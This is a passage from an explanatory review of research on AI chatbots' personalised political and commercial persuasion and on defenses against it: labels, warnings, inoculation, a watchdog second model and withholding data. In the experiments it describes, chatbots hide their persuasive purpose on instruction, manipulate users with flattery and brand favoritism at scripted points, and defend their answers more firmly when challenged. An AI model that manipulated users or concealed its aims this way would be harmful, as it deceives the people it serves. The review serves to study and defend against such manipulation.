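The main argument for stricter rules is that existing ones mostly miss the harms that depend on profiles. The AI Act's bans require significant harm to people, so they don't clearly cover a party that makes contradictory promises to different voters. Those voters may not be worse off in a way that a regulator can measure. To address this, lawmakers could require campaigns to keep their chatbots' conversations and instructions for inspection. Participants at the EDPB's event made a similar proposal, which called for enough documentation to let regulators reconstruct a campaign from collecting data to delivering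 an ad.

Another argument is that privacy deserves protection even if tailoring hardly works. The voter didn't agree to let a party guess her religion, so she has a reason to object whether or not the guess changed her vote. This argument justifies the EU's ban on religious profiling more easily than the claim that tailored persuasion is irresistible.

Opponents can point to what has happened under the political advertising regulation. Bortoletto (2025) reported in *New EU rules on online political advertising come into force* that both companies and political actors criticized it when it took effect. Participants at the EDPB's event said that many platforms and publishers had cut back on political advertising or stopped offering it because avoiding the rules was easier than following them. They said small publishers couldn't afford consent systems. Some didn't know whether they could use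 IP addresses to show a local candidate's ad only to people in the right area. Several warned that voters were learning less about elections as a result. Most of these claims came from people with an interest in the outcome, but strict rules plausibly hurt a new local party more than a well-known one.

Stricter rules could also prevent useful explanations. A voter who is short of money has good reason to want to know about the rebate, and a chatbot that ignored her question about payday would be less helpful without being any more honest. Rules that penalize tailoring itself could push campaigns toward generic messages, which would be less relevant to voters but, judging by the experiments, almost as persuasive.

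That last point seems to me the most important for deciding what to regulate. A ban on profiles would leave most of a model's persuasive effect in place, so it can't be the main protection against mass persuasion. Rules about who controls an assistant's political behavior, and whether outsiders can check it, would protect people more. The case for limiting profiles is strongest for sensitive attributes and for people whose circumstances make them easy to exploit.

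## Can people be protected by labels, preparation or withholding data?

To use someone's profile, a persuader has to get the information, fit a message to it and persuade the person. Withholding data is meant to stop the first step, and a model that refused to tailor would stop the second. Labels, training and warning tools are meant to help people resist the message once it reaches them. So far, telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has worked best, and much better than telling them that it is an AI or that the message was tailored to them.

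### "This is an AI"

The simplest label tells people they are talking to a machine, which EU law now requires of chatbots unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label in the week before the requirement took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a campaign's chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without it.

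Readers of a written message are less likely to know who wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies that few people had strong opinions about. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written it and 31% thought an AI had. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-written changed this by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Among older participants, though, messages labeled as AI-written were about 3 points less persuasive than those labeled as written by a human expert.

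Several studies reviewed by Rogiers and colleagues found that people think less of a message once they learn that an AI wrote it, but knowing this doesn't always make the message less influential. In one of those studies, readers rated the AI as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A label gives viewers a good reason to stop treating an image as evidence, but an argument can be just as sound whoever wrote it.

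### Do people argue less with an AI?

An AI label might even help the persuader. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Everyone talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to another person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many regarded an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

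Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a human. The two groups did not differ clearly in how much they argued back. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with conspiracy theories of all kinds and found that the label made no meaningful difference.

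Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and that people have become warier of AI. Their result may also be somewhat too large, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were harder to persuade, excluding them would make the human label look more effective. However, they resembled the remaining participants in age, education and initial belief.

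### "This was tailored to you"

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific label in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They showed British political ads to people who scored either high or low on openness to experience. Each person rated five ads that didn't target their personality and ten that did. Five of the targeted ads appeared under a popup that people had to close before continuing. In the later studies, the popup's message was that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

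The table shows differences in ratings on a five-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of targeted ads | Reduction from the popup | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | −0.044 to 0.097 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | −0.039 to 0.106 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.001 to 0.126 |

On average, the popup removed a little under a quarter of the targeting advantage. Carrella and colleagues conclude that it had no practical effect, but their test treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible. By that standard, a popup could remove more than half of the advantage in each study and still count as having no practical effect. The studies show that the popup doesn't eliminate the advantage, but it may reduce it somewhat.

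The popup may have failed because some people took it as a recommendation, since an ad that suits someone's personality might be one they would like to see. Participants also knew that the researchers had learned their personality from surveys they had filled in, which is less alarming than a platform inferring it. And since the researchers measured how persuasive the ads seemed, participants could truthfully call an ad well targeted even if the warning had made them distrust it.

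Earlier, Matz and colleagues tested two disclosures with 471 people who compared iPhone ads. One group learned that GPT-3 had written the ads. A second group also learned that the researchers had asked for ads tailored to different personalities, such as outgoing or reserved. A third group learned neither. People's personalities predicted which ads they preferred about equally well in all three groups. But everyone saw both versions of each ad, and the disclosure didn't tell them which version suited their own personality.

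### "This is the attribute used"

A label that names the attribute used to tailor a message gives the reader more information than one that says only that the message is tailored. For example, a notice might read, "This ad stresses security because our data suggests you are anxious." The reader could then check whether the guess is right and whether it is relevant to the product.

Indirect evidence suggests that telling people which personal attribute a message was tailored to could weaken the message. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which ads worked less well once people learned that the advertiser had used information in ways they found unacceptable, such as inferring it without their input. In the flood-defense experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a neutral assistant was less persuasive when it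 openly referred to people's work and hobbies, although it did so to explain its arguments, not to warn anyone.

Platforms' existing notices may be too vague to have this effect. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button gives only superficial information, and only to people who click it.

### "This is trying to persuade you"

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its purpose. People in this group moved 6.3 points toward the chatbot's position, about half as far as those who saw only the label. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and thought worse of the campaign.

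Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result with a short general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that tried to change their views, and the warning reduced the change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take made no detectable further difference.

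The 48% figure may be too high or too low. People without a warning moved 8.42 points on average, and the average reduction was 2.06 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the topics differently. But the models argued against people's initial views, and people who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again. A warning can't prevent that drift, so it may have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

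Anyone can give this general warning without knowing a chatbot's instructions, but a disclosure like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested depends on the campaign being honest about its own chatbot. The warning and the disclosure may both lose their effect as people get used to seeing them, and neither paper tested repeated exposure. Disclosure may also do less in shopping, where "Sponsored" labels with a warning did not significantly reduce choices of promoted books.

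These warnings target persuasion in general, and the researchers don't report giving their models profiles. The warnings may still help against tailored messages, because most of a tailored message's effect doesn't depend on the profile.

### How inoculation works

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease through vaccination, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the two usual parts of this inoculation as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation of the misleading argument in advance.

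A lesson on tailored persuasion might begin by warning that chatbots can use personal details to sell things. It could then show a weak example, such as "As a fellow dog owner, you'll see why this investment fund is right for you," and explain that owning a dog has nothing to do with the fund's fees or risks. The lesson is meant to help people recognize the same trick later, when it involves their children or their religion. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a meta-analysis in which resistance extended to arguments that the lessons hadn't covered.

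Much of the recent evidence concerns misinformation in news and social media posts. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. Inoculation games and videos both made people better at telling reliable and unreliable content apart. But unlike a news post, a chatbot can change its argument when the reader objects.

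### Learning about one's own personality

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried a way of preparing people specifically for targeted ads. They showed women in Britain ten beauty ads from the Facebook campaign by Matz and her co-authors, five written for extraverts and five for introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In the first experiment, some of the 284 women completed a short extraversion questionnaire and saw how they compared with other people. They then got 90% of the ads right, compared with 64% for women who had completed an unrelated questionnaire. Part of this gain may be an artifact, because the researchers used the questionnaire score to decide which answers were correct, and the feedback had told participants their score.

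The second experiment, with 544 women, avoids this problem because nobody got feedback until after judging the ads. Women who completed the extraversion questionnaire got 83% right, while those who only read a description of extraversion got 72%, about the same as women who read about an unrelated trait. Knowing which trait the advertiser was targeting apparently wasn't enough, and people had to think about themselves.

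The researchers didn't test whether women who spotted the targeted ads were less persuaded by them. It would also be hard to prepare for a chatbot this way, since it could use dozens of attributes and change its approach mid-conversation.

### Training people to think like a model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether preparation protects people from models that tailor their messages. Some participants played a short game in which they acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. The game included examples of how models use emotion and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

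The 274 participants then talked to a GPT-4o agent that adapted its messages to their demographics. It asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended hotels. Compared with the video, the game lowered the agent's odds of success by 42% (P = 0.045). For example, if the agent persuaded half of the people who watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who played the game.

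The result is promising but uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about two-thirds. Every agent tailored its messages, so we also can't tell from the experiment whether the game protected people from tailoring in particular.

### Resisting bad arguments or all arguments

A defense can reduce persuasion just by making people stubborn. Suppose someone believes 80 out of 100 true claims and 40 out of 100 false ones. If training lowers these numbers to 60 and 20, the person believes fewer falsehoods but also rejects more truths. If training lowers only the second number, to 20, the person has become better at telling true claims from false ones.

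The larger reanalysis found the second effect, although some researchers had worried that inoculation games mostly had the first. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford treats the reanalysis as a direct rebuttal of an earlier analysis of just eight studies.

Warnings about chatbots look less selective. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. They instructed it to stay truthful and argue for the consensus view among economists, and they warned some participants beforehand that it was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). It also led people to write more and argue back more, even against arguments that most economists would accept.

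The game by Fan and colleagues also lowered the agent's success rate in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. Among people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no stated cause. That could be a sign of better judgment, but the players who chose to pay may have differed in other ways from the non-players who did.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI after their warning, but people could trust AI as much as before and still reject a good argument. Their topics mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments couldn't show whether people became more selective about which arguments they accepted.

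An ideal warning would make people check claims instead of dismissing them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning's wording can help in medical decisions. People followed fewer of an AI's incorrect suggestions when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right, although the two figures are equivalent.

### A second assistant that watches the first

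A warning may work better if it appears when someone needs it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool in which a separate model reads a conversation and an animated dog alerts the user to manipulation. The tool looks for excessive flattery, favoritism toward a brand, claims to have human feelings, harmful guidance and changes the user didn't ask for.

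Researchers tested a tool that alerts people to manipulation during a chatbot conversation. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at scripted points. People followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with live alerts. When they also had to write a response to each alert, they followed 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from having no tool. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect either. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits from the written responses or the briefing.

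People who got live alerts were no better at pointing out manipulation themselves. In every group, most people flagged none of the manipulative messages. They flagged flattery less than any other tactic and went along with it more. The alerts seem to have made people more cautious without teaching them to recognize the tactics.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them toward a product but often chose it anyway. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested another interface for exposing manipulation during a chat, argues that researchers should measure recognition, trust and resistance separately. It also suggests that the safest response to a manipulative agent may be to stop talking to it.

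Checking a model's answers with a second, independent model could be useful because challenging the first one may not help. According to MIT Sloan, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a model's suggestions, its replies defended the original answer more strongly the harder they pushed. MIT Sloan recommends checking answers outside the chat and using separate AI judges.

Tailoring would be harder to spot than flattery because a tailored argument can look ordinary. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* proposes a browser extension that learns its user's personality and warns them when a political ad fits it suspiciously well. The extension would need its own profile of the user and would raise false alarms about ads that suit someone by chance. The second assistant could instead ask the same question several times with different personal details, then show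 the user how the answers change.

### What withholding data can achieve

People can also try to give a persuader less information. Switching off memory stops an assistant from using details from old chats in new ones, but it can still use everything in the current chat. In the fuel tax example, with memory off, the chatbot could have used the voter's remark about choir in the conversation where she made it, but not in a new one the following week.

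People can withhold facts about themselves, but a model can still infer things from the rest of the conversation. They could also have a program rewrite their messages in a neutral style, which would remove slang or phrasing that might suggest their age or where they grew up. The content would still be revealing, since "I sing in a choir on Sunday mornings" suggests that the writer goes to church, however it is phrased.

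Other data may reveal what people withhold. Matz and colleagues list research that estimated psychological traits from profile pictures, credit card spending and smartphone sensors. Carrella and colleagues note that platforms can predict information about people who don't use them.

Withholding personal data can bring only a small benefit, since the profile accounted for only about 5% of the models' average effect in the large conversation study. A short warning protected people far more in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand. Switching off an assistant's memory may also achieve little, because the five-day relationship advice trial found no clear sign that memory made people rely too heavily on the assistant.

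Giving a model false personal information might protect people better than withholding it. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages written for the wrong profile were on average half as persuasive as generic ones, although not on every issue. But lying to an assistant would also make its ordinary help worse.

Withholding data may matter much more for people with an exploitable weakness. A model like those Williams and colleagues trained would be less able to single out a recovering addict who never mentions addiction. But people with such a weakness often have the most to gain from telling an assistant about it.

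### What a model could refuse to do

Developers could train models to refuse to tailor political or commercial persuasion to individuals. If the models still made the most persuasive untailored arguments they could, this training would have the same small average effect as withholding data. It would do more to prevent persuasion that requires a profile, such as making contradictory promises to different voters.

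Models might protect people more by refusing to hide a persuasive purpose. The model that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used was instructed to conceal its goal, and people resisted it much better once they saw those instructions. If models told users when a company or campaign had instructed them to persuade, disclosure wouldn't depend on the company or campaign. Campaigns could get around this by running an open model, but many would probably find it easier to use a commercial one.

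### Which defenses have the best evidence?

The table ranks the defenses by how good the evidence is that they reduce persuasion by AI.

| Defense | Evidence that it protects people |
|---|---|
| Warning of an intent to persuade | Three experiments with about 4,700 people, by two teams that measured opinions before and after |
| Live alerts from a second assistant | One small experiment with a clear effect on choices |
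| Training in how models work | One small experiment with a barely significant effect on choices |
| Inoculation | Strong for misinformation, but a briefing had no clear effect in a chat |
| Reflecting on one's personality | Two experiments on detecting ads, neither of which measured resistance |
| Saying that a message is tailored | Four studies of ratings or preferences, with little or no effect |
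| Withholding data | Indirect evidence that the average benefit is small |
| Saying that the speaker is an AI | Large experiments that mostly found no protection |

The table omits refusals by the model because the evidence for them comes from experiments that tested something else. The middle of the ranking could easily change, since a single larger trial of live alerts or training would outweigh the existing ones. The top and bottom are less likely to change. Lawmakers have so far mostly emphasized telling people that they are talking to a machine, though most chatbot users already know this.
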